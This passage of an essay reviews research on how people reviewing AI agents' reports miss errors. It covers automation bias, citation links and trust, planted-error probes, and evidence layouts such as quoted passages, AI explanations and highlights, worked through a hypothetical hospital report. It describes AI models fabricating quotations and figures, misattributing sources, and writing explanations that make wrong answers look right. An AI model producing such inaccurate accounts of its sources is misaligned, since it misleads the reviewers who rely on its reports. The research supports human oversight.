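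### Programmers who missed an agent's mistakes

Coding agents make this convenient to test with current AI, because researchers can plant a fault in the code and see who finds it. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people each complete six small programming tasks with an agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In another two, it had a fault that made an automatic check fail, and a comment pointed to the problem. In the remaining two, it had a silent defect, which the check did not detect. The instructions explained that the check covered only basic functions.

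The participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. This corresponds to the share checked multiplied by the catch rate, because participants could miss a defect either by not looking closely or by looking and not seeing it. Dissanayake and colleagues observed both. Some participants ran only generic checks, some never tried an input that would have exposed the fault, and some misread the evidence in front of them.

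Participants had little sense of when they had missed a defect. In 79% of the missed cases with a valid rating, they rated their confidence that the program met all the requirements at four or five out of five. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they found the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. Part of that gap may be time spent repairing the defect, so the gap isn't proof that five more minutes would have helped. Skill seemed to matter. Advanced programmers resolved 57% of the defects and beginners 17%, although there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. Frequent use of AI agents made no difference.

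A visible failure seems to have made people more alert, but only briefly. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a task with a failed check, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Those 11 tasks came from only six people, so the true drop could be much smaller. The success rate also rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. Participants had seen their first-round results by then, which fits Mackworth's finding about feedback, but practice could also explain the rise.

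Passing the automatic check in this study, much like having a working link in a report, does little to show that the result is right.

None of these experiments tested tired reviewers on agent-written reports. Dissanayake and colleagues' study comes closest, but its participants reviewed code, and the study did not tire or rush them. In the interviews that preceded the experiment, one AI user said, "When I am rushing, I am more mindless". The idea that a tired official misses more wrong figures is an inference from experiments with clocks, luggage, blood cells and code. The inference is reasonable because similar failures occur in such different tasks, but the percentages don't transfer. The 39%, for example, is not an estimate of how many errors an official would find in the hospital report.

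### Fewer errors, each one harder to catch

If these effects carry over, reviewers will probably be less likely to catch any particular error as agents improve, because errors will be rarer, the agents will be more consistent, and the remaining errors will probably be less obvious.

Checking also becomes a poor use of time as errors get rarer. In the hospital example, the official catches an average of one error per 20 minutes of checking. If the agent got only one figure in 400 wrong and the official still recognized four errors in five, each error caught would take 500 checks, or almost 17 hours. If the rarity of errors also halved the official's catch rate, it would take 33 hours. No reviewer will spend that long, and it's hard to call them careless for it.

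A lower catch rate may hardly matter if there are far fewer errors to catch. The baggage experiment supports this. If people miss 10% of the targets when half the bags contain one, and 40% when one bag in a hundred does, then among 1,000 bags they would miss 50 targets in the first case and four in the second. The number of misses falls by 92% even though the miss rate quadruples. Similarly, in the worked example, the official misses four of the five errors on average. If the agent made only one error, at most one would remain in the report, even if the official checked nothing.

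The objection holds if everything else stays the same. It may not, because people will use a better agent for more reports and more important decisions, and may stop keeping other records that would have exposed a mistake. An authority that approved 20 times as many reports, each with a tenth of the errors, would have twice as many errors before any checking. An absurd figure can also lead the official to send back the whole report, including its subtler errors. If an agent stopped making absurd mistakes but made as many subtle ones as before, it would make fewer errors in total, but more of the subtle ones might get through.

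Citations still fail often enough that anyone who opens a few links will soon find one that doesn't support its claim. In the PwC tests, at least 23% failed for every model. Wrong figures are probably rarer.

### Answering before seeing the agent's answer

One remedy is to make people commit to their own judgment before they see the AI's. Psychologists call this a cognitive forcing function. In the research that *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarizes, forcing functions reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations did when people had a single decision to make. In five studies with 731 people, explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking them took less effort than solving the problem alone.

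Forcing does not always work. *AI Watchdog* also cites a study of 373 people who used AI to help judge psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three forcing methods failed to reduce bias, particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites work in which forcing made automation bias worse, and mentions "alert fatigue" among physicians, in which people who see too many prompts learn to click through them.

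These experiments mostly concern judgments that a person can make unaided, but the official can't work out the median wait in Region C without a source. A form could open the cited page and have the official enter the figure before seeing the agent's number. For Region B, the official would type 83 and then see the agent's 71. For Regions C and F, the official would find no figure to type, because the cited pages lack them. For Region H, the official might well type 12,400 and overlook the word "forecast", and the ten regional lists would still add up to 412,000.

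That is three errors out of five, a catch rate of 0.6. If each answer takes two minutes, the official checks ten figures and can expect to catch 5 × 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.75 errors, compared with 1 from careful reading. The method helps more when the reviewer would otherwise just glance at the page and approve it. Because it takes so long, it is probably best kept for the two or three figures that the decision depends on.

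### Planting known errors

A manager can check whether reviewers are still paying attention by planting errors and counting how many the reviewers find. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends this for people who oversee agents. It also suggests watching for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same.

Airports have long tested their baggage screeners in a similar way. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, required in many countries, that projects a fake gun or explosive into the X-ray image of a real bag. A screener who spots it learns at once that it was a test. In the United States, screeners whose monthly scores fall below a set standard must take remedial training.

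Becker and colleagues tested whether planted targets also help people find real ones. In their first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among shapes resembling an L. They got no feedback on the 250 real displays, only one in ten of which contained a T. Adding 50 displays with planted Ts, and giving feedback on them, led the students to find more of the real Ts without raising more false alarms, but they took about 8% longer to decide that a display had no T. Later experiments suggested that the planted targets worked by making Ts seem more common, and that they helped mainly with targets that looked like the planted ones. Planting outdated values in reports might therefore teach reviewers to check the year but do little to help them notice a total that counts patients twice.

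Other experiments found a larger drawback, an increase in false alarms. Wolfe and colleagues had earlier tried seven remedies for missed rare targets, including slower responses and searching in pairs. Only bursts of common targets with feedback helped, and they also increased false alarms, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. Epping and colleagues saw the same trade-off in a field experiment with 290 people on a commercial platform for labeling medical images. A third of the images were known cases that came with feedback, and one in five of the rest showed a cancerous cell. When the known cases had the same proportion of cancerous cells, people missed roughly 35% to 40% of the real ones and raised false alarms on 10% to 15% of the healthy ones. Raising the proportion among the known cases to half reduced the misses and increased the false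 alarms. Each false alarm would make an official spend minutes checking a correct figure. A second reviewer may do as much good as planted cases, since *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not improve detection over having two people screen each image.

Measuring an official's detection rate takes many planted errors. An official who catches four out of five could have a true rate anywhere between 28% and 99%. Planting three errors in each of 20 reports would narrow the margin to about 12 points either way. The measured rate depends on both how much the official checks and how often they catch the errors in what they check. To separate the two, the software would also have to record which sources the official opened.

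The same count gives a rough estimate of how many errors are left in a report. If an official finds six of ten planted errors and three real ones, there were probably about five real errors, and two are still there. This works only if the real errors are as easy to find as the planted ones, and errors planted by changing digits will be too easy to find. The software has to keep a list of the planted figures and restore the originals before anyone uses the report.

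## Links to whole sources and where they appear

A source link, which opens a whole document or web page, lets the reviewer compare a figure with its source. But reviewers who never click the link may take its presence as a sign that someone has already checked the figure. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) interviewed eight young AI users. One said that a link "makes it seem like they actually went in and did research". Another said they would probably not open the source when in a rush.

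In the formula for errors caught, a link raises the share of figures checked if the reviewer opens it, and lowers that share if the reviewer skips the check because the link is there.

### Few people open the links

As in Kelley and colleagues' survey, most people say that they check. Only 39 of the 1,000 AI users whom Warren and colleagues surveyed said that they never did. Records of what people do differ from what they say. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, tracked the web browsing of 900 US adults for a month in 2025. When Google showed an AI-written summary above its search results, people clicked on a cited source in about 1% of visits. They clicked on ordinary search results in 8% of visits, compared with 15% when there was no summary.

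Many of those searches were probably trivial, and the 1% covers only the first three sources in each summary. A person who has to approve a report should open more links than that, but the rate can stay low even when people know they are supposed to judge accuracy. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine AI assistants. The students' hover rate on references peaked at about 22% and their click rate at about 12%, both with ChatGPT. They still rated their satisfaction with most of the assistants above four out of five.

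### Links and stated trust

*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) tested whether links make people trust an answer more. In March 2024, 303 people recruited online each asked a chatbot ten of their own questions and rated their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. Each group saw either no citations, one or five. Some people got relevant links, which a web search found after the chatbot wrote the answer, while others got random links from earlier participants' questions. Each citation was a small number that showed its web address when the mouse passed over it.

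Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five was too small to be meaningful. After adjusting for age, education and other traits, Ding and colleagues found that relevant links added 0.39 points compared with no links, and random links about 0.13. The 0.13 points could easily be chance, though their summary reports that the increase held even for random links. The analysis also treats each person's ten ratings as independent, which makes all the results look more certain than they are.

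People checked only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had citations, or about 10%, even though hovering over a citation number counted as a check. More than half of the people shown five citations checked at least once, compared with a quarter of those shown one. Trust was lower when people checked. Ding and colleagues expected this because they theorized that people monitor what they don't trust, but the study can't show whether the distrust came before or after the check. People who uncovered a random link did not trust the chatbot's next few answers any less.

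*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) provides stronger evidence on bad links. In a preregistered experiment with 4,927 participants, some people saw AI-written search summaries with reference links, on topics such as inflation and vaccines, and others saw summaries without links. The links increased people's trust in the summaries and their willingness to share them with a friend. Broken and invented links had as much effect as valid ones. People with links also clicked more and spent longer on the results, so links can increase checking as well as trust, though perhaps partly because there was more to click on.

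The effect on trust seems small and doesn't appear everywhere. Li and Aral found a clear increase for only three of their nine topics. Warren and colleagues showed 5,151 people a screenshot of a single chatbot answer, and adding source icons made little or no difference to their ratings. Participants couldn't click on the icons in a screenshot, so the icons could only have worked by reassuring them.

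The same people were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. They rated the accuracy of correct answers at 3.78 out of 5 and of incorrect ones at 3.63. One incorrect answer put the starting dose of a blood-pressure drug five times too high.

### Links and accepted answers

Whether a reviewer approves a wrong figure matters more than how the reviewer feels about the report. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) came closer to measuring this, in a preregistered experiment with 308 people. Each person answered eight difficult yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. They had help from a fictitious AI model called Theta and didn't know it was wrong half the time. Half of Theta's answers came with three links, all to real and relevant pages. Half came with a written explanation.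 The table shows how often people gave the same answer as Theta.

| Theta's answer | Without links | With links |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, no explanation | 78.2% | 68.2% |
| Wrong, with explanation | 82.8% | 76.9% |
| Right, no explanation | 67.2% | 73.4% |
| Right, with explanation | 78.2% | 79.9% |

People accepted fewer wrong answers and slightly more right ones when the answers had links. For answers with an explanation, links reduced the acceptance of wrong answers by only six points. An agent's report is closer to these answers because its figures sit in paragraphs of fluent text.

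Of the 308 people, 189 never clicked a link. When Theta was wrong and supplied links, people opened at least one link in a quarter of cases. They then gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% when they ignored the links and 19.5% when they had none. People chose whether to click, so those who did may have been more careful anyway. Even after opening a relevant page, they went along with the wrong answer in 63% of cases. In the formula, the share checked was about 0.25 and the catch rate about 0.37.

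People may check sources even less when no one is watching, as when an official works alone at a desk. Before their online experiment, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people on a video call as they answered similar questions with ChatGPT and thought aloud. These people checked sources in 64% of the cases where sources were available, compared with 26% in the experiment.

Kim and colleagues' results are compatible with the idea that links breed misplaced trust, though they seem to contradict it. Ding and colleagues asked how much people trusted an answer, while Kim and colleagues recorded whether people adopted it and asked how confident they were in their final answers. When Theta was wrong and gave no explanation, links made people somewhat less likely to accept the error. Links also raised average confidence from 4.92 to 5.43 out of 7, although 68% of the answers that people gave with links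 were wrong.

The tasks also differed. In Ding and colleagues' study, people asked whatever they liked, had nothing to decide afterwards, and could see a web address when they checked. In Kim and colleagues' study, people had to commit to an answer and could read the page. Most people get the questions in that study wrong unaided, so a good source could correct many errors.

In Kim and colleagues' study, whether an answer had links affected how some people judged it, even when they didn't open them. In written comments, 29 people said they had rejected answers because there were no links. A reviewer loses this cue when an agent attaches a link to every figure, including the invented ones.

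Real agents' links are also worse than Theta's, since many lead to pages that don't support the claim. Kim and colleagues warn that broken or irrelevant links could make a wrong answer look more trustworthy. Li and Aral's results on stated trust are consistent with this, but none of these experiments tested whether bad links lead people to accept more wrong answers. A link to the right document probably does the official more good than harm, though most of the good depends on opening it.

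### Four places to put the sources

Designers might hope that people would check more if sources were easier to see or reach. All nine assistants that Ouyang and Narechania examined in July 2025 placed references in the running text. Six also used a sidebar, five used a footer, and two used a header above the answer.

He and Liu (2026), in *Seeing to Think?*, compared four layouts in an experiment with 372 people. Each person questioned an AI agent that searched the web, and wrote a short essay on a policy issue such as universal health care. They had to exchange at least four rounds of messages with the agent and cite at least four sources. In every layout, the agent's answers had small clickable citation numbers in the text. The layouts also offered the same details about each source (its title, its website and a short snippet of text) but put them in different places:

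| Layout | Where the source details appear | Hovers | Times a source was open | Total reading time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsible list | Behind a button above the answer, until the reader clicks it | 24 | 4.5 | 69 seconds |
| Hover card | In a small box, while the mouse is over a citation number | 23 | 1.2 | 23 seconds |
| Footer | In a list at the end of each answer, always visible | 36 | 2.2 | 41 seconds |
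| Aligned sidebar | In a column beside the text, each level with its citation where possible | 41 | 2.6 | 52 seconds |

The numbers are averages per person for the whole session, and the hover counts include hovers over both citation numbers and source details. People hovered often in every layout but opened fewer than one source per round. The agent gave each person about 26 citations, so the number of source openings was about 17% of the number of citations with the collapsible list and 5% with hover cards. Each source stayed open for 15 to 20 seconds on average. Reading times varied so widely that a few people probably did much of the reading.

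He and Liu suggest that people read more with the collapsible list because deliberately opening it commits them to reading. A simpler explanation may be that people clicked to find out what the source was. Hover cards let them see a source's title and snippet without opening it, but when the list was closed, clicking the number was a quick way to see what it referred to. The extra clicks may therefore not mean that people checked more carefully.

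The sidebar kept sources in view while people wrote. After writing, sidebar users turned to the sources next 52% of the time, compared with 32% for people with the collapsible list. People with the footer used fewer citations after the fourth round, which He and Liu attribute to the effort of going back to lists under earlier answers. This finding rests on a minority of participants, because most had stopped by then. A footer at the end of a long report would cause a similar problem, because the official would have to leave the figure, find its source in the list and find the figure again.

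An AI model, GPT-5.1, scored the essays for critical thinking, including how well they combined several sources. Sidebar users scored worse than people with the collapsible list when the agent gave few citations, and better when it gave many. Based on He and Liu's published coefficients, the two groups would score equally somewhere between 14 and 24 citations per session. He and Liu suggest that the sidebar acts as an external memory, which is worth the distraction only when there is a lot to keep track of. Hover cards had a narrower benefit. As the number of citations rose, people with hover cards scored better for evaluating evidence, but they also found the task more demanding.

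The evidence for using a sidebar in a report with 40 citations is weak, even though 40 is well past the break-even point. He and Liu did not assign the number of citations at random. People who asked the agent more questions probably received more citations, and may have been more engaged to begin with. The analysis also compared three layouts with the collapsible list on six skills and two combined scores, so a few differences could have appeared by chance.

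The layouts did not measurably change how much people trusted the agent. He and Liu conclude that designers can make sources more prominent without deterring users, even if that is somewhat less convenient.

The experiment measured attention, so it gives some evidence about how much people check but can't show which layout helps them catch wrong figures. He and Liu planted no errors and asked nobody to look for any. Participants also needed four of the sources for their essays, so they had a reason to handle them that a reviewer doesn't have.

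### Finding the five errors in 90-page documents

Suppose every link in the hospital report works but opens a 90-page document at its first page. The official then has to find the right place before checking anything.

| Wrong figure | What the official has to do | What the link can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Median wait of 94 days, Region C | Search for "94", "median" and "hip replacement", then look through any tables that the search can't read | This document doesn't support the figure |
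| 38% waiting over 18 weeks, Region F | Run similar searches, then make sure that the percentage doesn't follow from other numbers in the document | This document doesn't support the figure |
| Average wait of 71 days, Region B | Find the right "71" among any others, then follow the column up to its heading | The 71 is for 2023, and the value for 2025 is 83 |
| 12,400 patients waiting, Region H | Find the number and read the caption above it, or notice the date of the plan | The number is a forecast |
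| 412,000 patients in all regions | Open ten documents, find ten totals and add them up | Nothing, because the footnote about overlapping lists is in a document that the report doesn't cite |

Given enough time, the official can find four of the five errors by following the links. The official would have to search the other 24 documents to learn that the 94 days was invented and the 38% was attributed to the wrong source.

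Confirming that a number is absent from a document takes longer than finding one that is there. A failed search proves little, as one of the researchers in Visani Scozzi and colleagues' study found. The 94 days could be in a scanned table or appear as 13.4 weeks. An official who has searched for three minutes without finding the figure may well accept it anyway. Invented figures are therefore among the hardest to reject when the link is to a whole document.

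If finding the right place takes two minutes and reading it carefully takes another two, the official can check five figures in 20 minutes. The official can then expect to catch 5 × 0.125 × 0.8 = 0.5 errors, half as many as when each link opens at the right page. Checking the national total alone would take 40 minutes. If the official spent only 15 to 20 seconds on each document, as He and Liu's participants did, the official would hardly get past the table of contents.

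The official could catch only one error, the forecast for Region H, without opening anything, because a plan from March 2025 can't contain a measurement for that December. A sidebar, footer or hover card that included each source's date would put the two dates close together. He and Liu's source cards showed the title, website and snippet, and a designer could add the date to them.

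## Showing the supporting passage beside the claim

A claim-level citation points to the exact passage or table cell that is supposed to support the claim, so the reviewer doesn't have to search a 90-page document for it.

The report could show the evidence for the average wait in Region B in different ways. It could print a verbatim passage, in this case the relevant part of the table. It could open the regional document at the right page and highlight the 71. Or it could print an AI model's explanation, such as "The regional table confirms an average wait of 71 days." The passage and the highlight show the official the source's own words, whereas the explanation is a model's account of the source and can contain the same mistake as the report.

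Exact wording also makes checking faster. *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum* (Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin, 2024) tested this with 31 online workers, who checked cited sentences in AI answers. Some answers were mostly word-for-word quotations, while in others the AI had reworded, condensed or added to the quotations. Rewording alone raised checking time per sentence by more than 40%, and some of the freest answers took three times as long. Readers have to make sure that even an exact quotation fits its original context, but with a paraphrase they also have to compare the meaning.

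The workers found answers made of quotations less useful, so few people would want a whole report in that style. As a compromise, the agent can write in its own words and print the source's words beside each figure.

The software has to copy those words from the document, because an AI model that types them out may get them wrong. In *Glanceable Verification Indicators for AI-Assisted Storytelling*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built an assistant for writers of climate stories and told its model to quote verbatim. A program then compared the 1,340 quotations with the documents. It found a weak or partial match for 84 of them, and the researchers confirmed by hand that 79 were wrong. The model had fabricated 37, credited 36 to the wrong source and paraphrased the other six. At that rate, two or three of the 40 passages in the hospital report would be wrong. If the agent supplies only the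 location and the software copies the words, the passage will at least come from the document.

### An experiment with 162 people

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, compared a whole document, retrieved passages and an AI explanation. They recruited 162 members of the public in the United States. Each person marked 15 answers as correct or incorrect. An AI model had extracted the answers from three science news articles about threatened animals, covering five details per article, such as the study's location and main finding.

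On average, 30% of the answers were wrong. The researchers asked the model for plausible but incorrect answers, then edited them to match the correct ones in format and detail. In an article about the capercaillie, a Scottish bird, the real finding was that feeding predators cut nest predation from 53% to 22%. The wrong answer was a 35% rise in breeding success and a 70% drop in predator sightings.

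The researchers randomly assigned 54 people to each form of evidence. One group got the whole article as a searchable PDF, another got the three paragraphs that a standard keyword search ranked closest to the answer, and the last got an AI explanation. The researchers had instructed the model to justify the answer, but they told participants that a different AI would check the answer and explain whether it was correct. The model disputed some wrong answers instead of justifying them, and the researchers kept those explanations.

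| | Whole PDF | Three passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time per answer | 45.8 seconds | 33.0 seconds | 25.4 seconds |
| Judgments that were right | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |

The differences in overall accuracy could be chance, and all three groups were about equally confident. The last row is more worrying, because people with explanations accepted far more than 70% of the answers when only 70% were correct. Someone who looked only at the first two rows might miss this and choose the explanation, which nearly halved the time with little apparent downside.

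### The catch rates behind the averages

Overall accuracy hides missed errors because most of the answers were right. Someone who accepted everything would have scored 70%. Accuracy and acceptance together are enough to work out the catch rate. Call the catch rate *c*, and the share of correct answers that people accepted *r*:

*accuracy = 0.7r + 0.3c*

*acceptance = 0.7r + 0.3(1 − c)*

Subtracting the second line from the first removes *r* and leaves:

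*c = 0.5 + (accuracy − acceptance) / 0.6*

| Derived from the published averages | Whole PDF | Three passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 74% | 81% | 41% |
| Correct answers rejected | 9% | 16% | 2% |

These percentages are derived, not published, and they are approximate because the share of wrong answers was 30% only on average. Irons and colleagues also analyzed the wrong answers separately, and their results are consistent with the derived rates. People with explanations did significantly worse than people with the passages (by 1.78 standard deviations) and people with the PDF (by 1.18). The seven-point difference between the passages and the PDF could be due to chance.

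People who read explanations therefore missed about six wrong answers in ten. They also trusted the AI that had extracted the answers more, rating it 5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.1 for people with the PDF and 4.3 for people with passages. They didn't trust the explanations any more than the other groups trusted their evidence. The explanations seem to have made the original answers look better.

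### Twenty minutes with each form of evidence

If the official worked at these speeds and caught errors at these rates, 20 minutes with the hospital report would look like this:

| | Whole PDF | Three passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figures checked, out of 40 | 26 | 36 | 40 |
| Wrong figures caught, out of 5 | 2.4 | 3.7 | 2.0 |
| Correct figures rejected, out of 35 | 2.1 | 5.0 | 0.7 |

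With explanations, the official would finish all 40 figures in 17 minutes but catch the fewest errors. With passages, the official would catch the most errors but also reject about nine figures, five of them correct. If each rejected figure took two minutes to settle, settling them would take another 17 minutes. The extra work would be easier to manage in an office that can send doubtful figures back to the agent than in one where the official has to resolve them.

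Irons and colleagues suspect that people rejected an answer when the passages didn't contain enough to confirm it. This fits their results, in which acceptance was lowest for answers that combined information from different parts of an article, such as a list of threats.

Several assumptions make the catches in the table optimistic. The participants faced errors in 30% of answers, compared with one in eight in the hospital report, and people tend to miss more errors when errors are rare. The published times cover only correct judgments, so they leave out the time people spent on answers they judged wrongly. The researchers also discarded articles for which a participant had barely opened the evidence, so the catch rates describe people who look at the evidence, which many reviewers don't do. The calculation also leaves no time for reading the report.

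The participants were lay people with no stake in the result. Professionals who know the material might be harder to persuade with an explanation and might need less time with the passages.

The experiment particularly overstates how well the PDF would work for the hospital report, because participants judged five answers from each news article and could read it once for all five. The hospital report draws 40 figures from 25 documents, an average of fewer than two per document. The earlier estimate for 90-page documents was 0.5 errors in 20 minutes, so passages probably have a larger advantage over long documents than this experiment suggests.

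Most of the wrong answers in the experiment also didn't closely match anything in the article. Among the five hospital errors, this is true only of the 94 days and the 38%. The ranking of passages above explanations is more reliable than the numbers in the table.

### Passages and explanations together

Showing an explanation and a passage together might combine the speed of the explanation with the safety of the passage. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 80 online workers. Each worker judged 20 claims that other people had written to be hard to verify, such as one about Neptune's moons and the spacecraft that had visited the planet. One group of 16 saw only the claims, and four other groups of 16 each got a different kind of help as well. The explanations came from GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, which judged 78% of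 the claims correctly. The table shows how often the workers were right.

| Shown with the claim | Claims the AI explained correctly | Claims the AI explained wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 49% |
| Ten Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| AI explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| AI arguments for and against | 73% | 56% |

People did worse with a wrong explanation than with no help. Adding the wrong explanation to the passages seems to have lowered accuracy from 54% to 43%, although with 16 people in each group this difference could be due to chance. Quotations from the passages made the explanations convincing to many participants, even when the quotations or the reasoning were wrong.

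Showing people arguments for and against a claim reduced the damage from wrong explanations, but it also made people less accurate on claims that the AI would have explained correctly. The model sometimes made up facts to support the wrong side. For example, it ranked the baseball manager Joe Torre third for career wins in one argument and, correctly, fifth in the opposing one.

People in this experiment also took two and a half minutes to check each claim against ten paragraphs of about 188 words each, compared with one minute when they used an explanation. At that pace, the official would check eight figures in 20 minutes and catch at most one error on average. Checking a CSIRO answer against three paragraphs took 33 seconds. Those answers were easier, but the difference suggests that passages lose much of their advantage when there are too many of them.

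### Highlights that helped

Highlighting the supporting passage inside the document keeps the surrounding text in view. In *Traceable Text*, Kambhamettu, Flores and Head (2024) put AI summaries next to the medical notes they summarized. When readers hovered over a phrase in the summary, the matching passage in the note was highlighted. Twenty people answered questions about the notes, half of them with the highlighting and half with the same two texts without it.

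For summaries that contained an AI error, links raised the share of right answers from 12.5% (5 of 40) to 70% (28 of 40). For summaries that doctors had verified, the share rose from 75% to 90%, which could be chance. The researchers chose questions that forced people to notice where the summary and note disagreed, so the 70% is not a catch rate for ordinary reading. Without links, people rarely found the line that contradicted the summary, even though a typical note had only 300 words and was on the screen the whole time.

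Some evidence is harder to highlight because it depends on what the agent did on a page. For example, a health authority might publish waiting times on a web page with a menu for choosing the year. If the agent selected 2023, an ordinary link may open the page at 2025, and the reviewer will see a different number without knowing why.

*HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) presents a tool that picks out the pages an agent relied on, reopens them with the same filters, search terms and scroll position, and highlights the evidence in red. Fourteen people used it to check an agent's answers to tasks such as finding the cheapest student apartment in Detroit. For that task, the agent had searched in nearby Highland Park instead. Each person did four tasks with HANSEL and four with ordinary source links, and could read a log of the agent's steps either way.

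On the tasks they got right, people took an average of 130 seconds with HANSEL and 168 seconds without it. When the agent was wrong, they submitted the right answer on 19 of 28 tasks (67.9%) with HANSEL and 17 of 28 (60.7%) without it. Overall accuracy was 82.1% with HANSEL and 75.0% without it, and this difference was not significant either. The percentages understate how many errors people noticed, because participants had to find the right answer as well as reject the wrong one.

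Confidence rose much more clearly, from 4.82 to 6.05 out of 7. Zhang and colleagues observed that some participants accepted the answer after checking only that the agent had taken the expected steps, not whether those steps were correct. HANSEL saved time and made participants more confident than the accuracy results justify, but the study is too small to establish that it helped them catch errors.

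### Highlights that made wrong answers convincing

In *HoT*, Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) found a case where highlights did harm. They had AI models solve arithmetic and reading problems and mark the facts they used, both in the question and in the answer. Sixty-three students each judged ten answers as correct or incorrect, with up to two minutes per answer. Some saw the highlights, and others saw similar answers without them.

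| | With highlights | Without highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per answer | 47 seconds | 62 seconds |
| Judged correctly when the AI was right | 84.5% | 78.8% |
| Judged correctly when the AI was wrong | 54.8% | 72.2% |

Highlights made people faster and more willing to accept an answer, whether or not it was right. The share of wrong answers they caught fell by 17 points. Given how much the participants varied, that drop is unlikely to be due to chance, but the six-point gain on right answers could be.

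Part of the drop may come from the scoring. When someone ran out of time, the researchers recorded them as having judged the AI's answer "incorrect", which counted as a success if the AI was wrong. People without highlights were slower and probably ran out of time more often, so some of their catches may have been time-outs. The same rule would have lowered their score when the AI was right.

Nguyen and colleagues estimate that highlights would still raise overall accuracy by about three points, because AI models are usually right. This average is misleading for a reviewer who is looking for errors. If the official checked all 40 hospital figures at these rates, highlights would raise the share of correct judgments from 78% to 81% but reduce the number of errors caught from 3.6 to 2.7.

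With a time limit, faster checking with highlights makes up for the lower catch rate. In 20 minutes, the official could check 25 figures with highlights or 19 without, and would catch an average of 1.7 errors either way. An official who used the saved time for something other than checking more figures would catch fewer errors with highlights than without.

### Help with finding and help with deciding

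Irons and colleagues explain their results with older research on automation. Machines that gather information for people often improve the result, but if they also recommend a decision, people can become worse at noticing errors because they engage less with the task. Retrieved passages save the reviewer a search and leave the judgment to them, while an explanation already contains a judgment. Kim and colleagues' experiment fits this pattern, since people agreed with wrong answers more often when the AI explained them.

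The CSIRO explanations were a severe test because the model was told to defend every answer. A model that looked for faults might do better, and its verdicts could serve as warnings. The results still count against a common design in which the agent that wrote a claim also writes a note on why it is right.

Highlights helped in one study and misled people in another, perhaps because the errors were different. In the medical notes, an error was often a mismatch between a phrase and a passage, and the highlight put the two side by side. In the arithmetic and reading problems, the AI had often used real facts but reasoned badly or overlooked another fact. One model, asked to count a football kicker's field goals in the last quarter, highlighted two and answered "two", but the text also mentioned a third. People accepted the answer. In another case, the model marked the right numbers but multiplied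 17 by 241 to get 4,100 instead of 4,097.

The model highlighted only the facts it had selected as important. Highlights therefore make it easier to check the facts an agent used, but may make it harder to notice the ones it missed.

### A passage without its caption

Selective quotation is the main weakness of printed passages. The passage can be real, match the figure digit for digit and still mislead, because the qualification stands just outside it. Readers can't check whether a quotation fits its context if the context isn't there. The hospital report would fail in this way if its passages were too short:

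| Wrong figure | A single sentence or table cell | The whole paragraph or table, with headings, caption and date |
|---|---|---|
| 94 days, Region C | No median wait, so the error is visible | No median wait, so the error is visible |
| 38%, Region F | No such percentage, so the error is visible | No such percentage, so the error is visible |
| 71 days, Region B | "71", which matches | The column heading is 2023 |
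| 12,400 patients, Region H | "12,400", which matches | The caption contains the word "forecast" |
| 412,000 patients in all regions | Ten totals that add up | Ten totals that add up |

The short version can expose two errors, and the longer version can expose four. At 33 seconds per figure, the official would catch 1.8 errors with the short version, which is no better than the estimate for AI explanations. With the longer version, the official would catch 3.6 errors at the same speed, or 2.4 if each check took 50 seconds. The extra context is worth including as long as it doesn't double the time per figure.

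An agent that has mistaken a forecast for a measurement may well choose a passage that fits its mistake, so it is safer to select the passage by a fixed rule. For a number in a table, the software could always include the row label, column heading, unit, caption and any footnote attached to the cell. For a number in running text, it could include the whole paragraph and the heading above it. In both cases, it should also show the document's title and date.

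The software should highlight the year and words such as "forecast" or "provisional" as well as the digits. This recommendation is an inference from the field goal example, and none of these experiments tested it.

Longer passages also fill the page. One of the writers in Xu and colleagues' study described the quotations in the assistant's answers as "a big wall of text". Forty paragraphs as long as those in the Wikipedia experiment would add about 7,500 words to the hospital report. A side panel that shows only the passage for the figure the official has selected would avoid this, though the official would have to click to see each passage.

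### Claims that need several passages

Some claims have no single supporting passage. Worledge and colleagues give the example of a question about whether the directors of two films came from the same country. Answering it took separate facts about each film and each director. When the AI condensed its quotations into a direct answer, cited sentences averaged 1.9 citations each, compared with 1.2 when it mostly quoted.

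Software often finds only some of the evidence for a claim that depends on more than one sentence. In an experiment by Si and colleagues, every claim needed at least two sentences from Wikipedia. The ten passages the software found for each claim included at least one of the necessary sentences for 93% of the claims, but all the necessary sentences for only 81.5%. People judged the claims less accurately when some of the evidence was missing. Doctors who reviewed the links in Kambhamettu and colleagues' system found 129 of 159 completely correct, and some of the faulty links led to only one of two relevant sentences.

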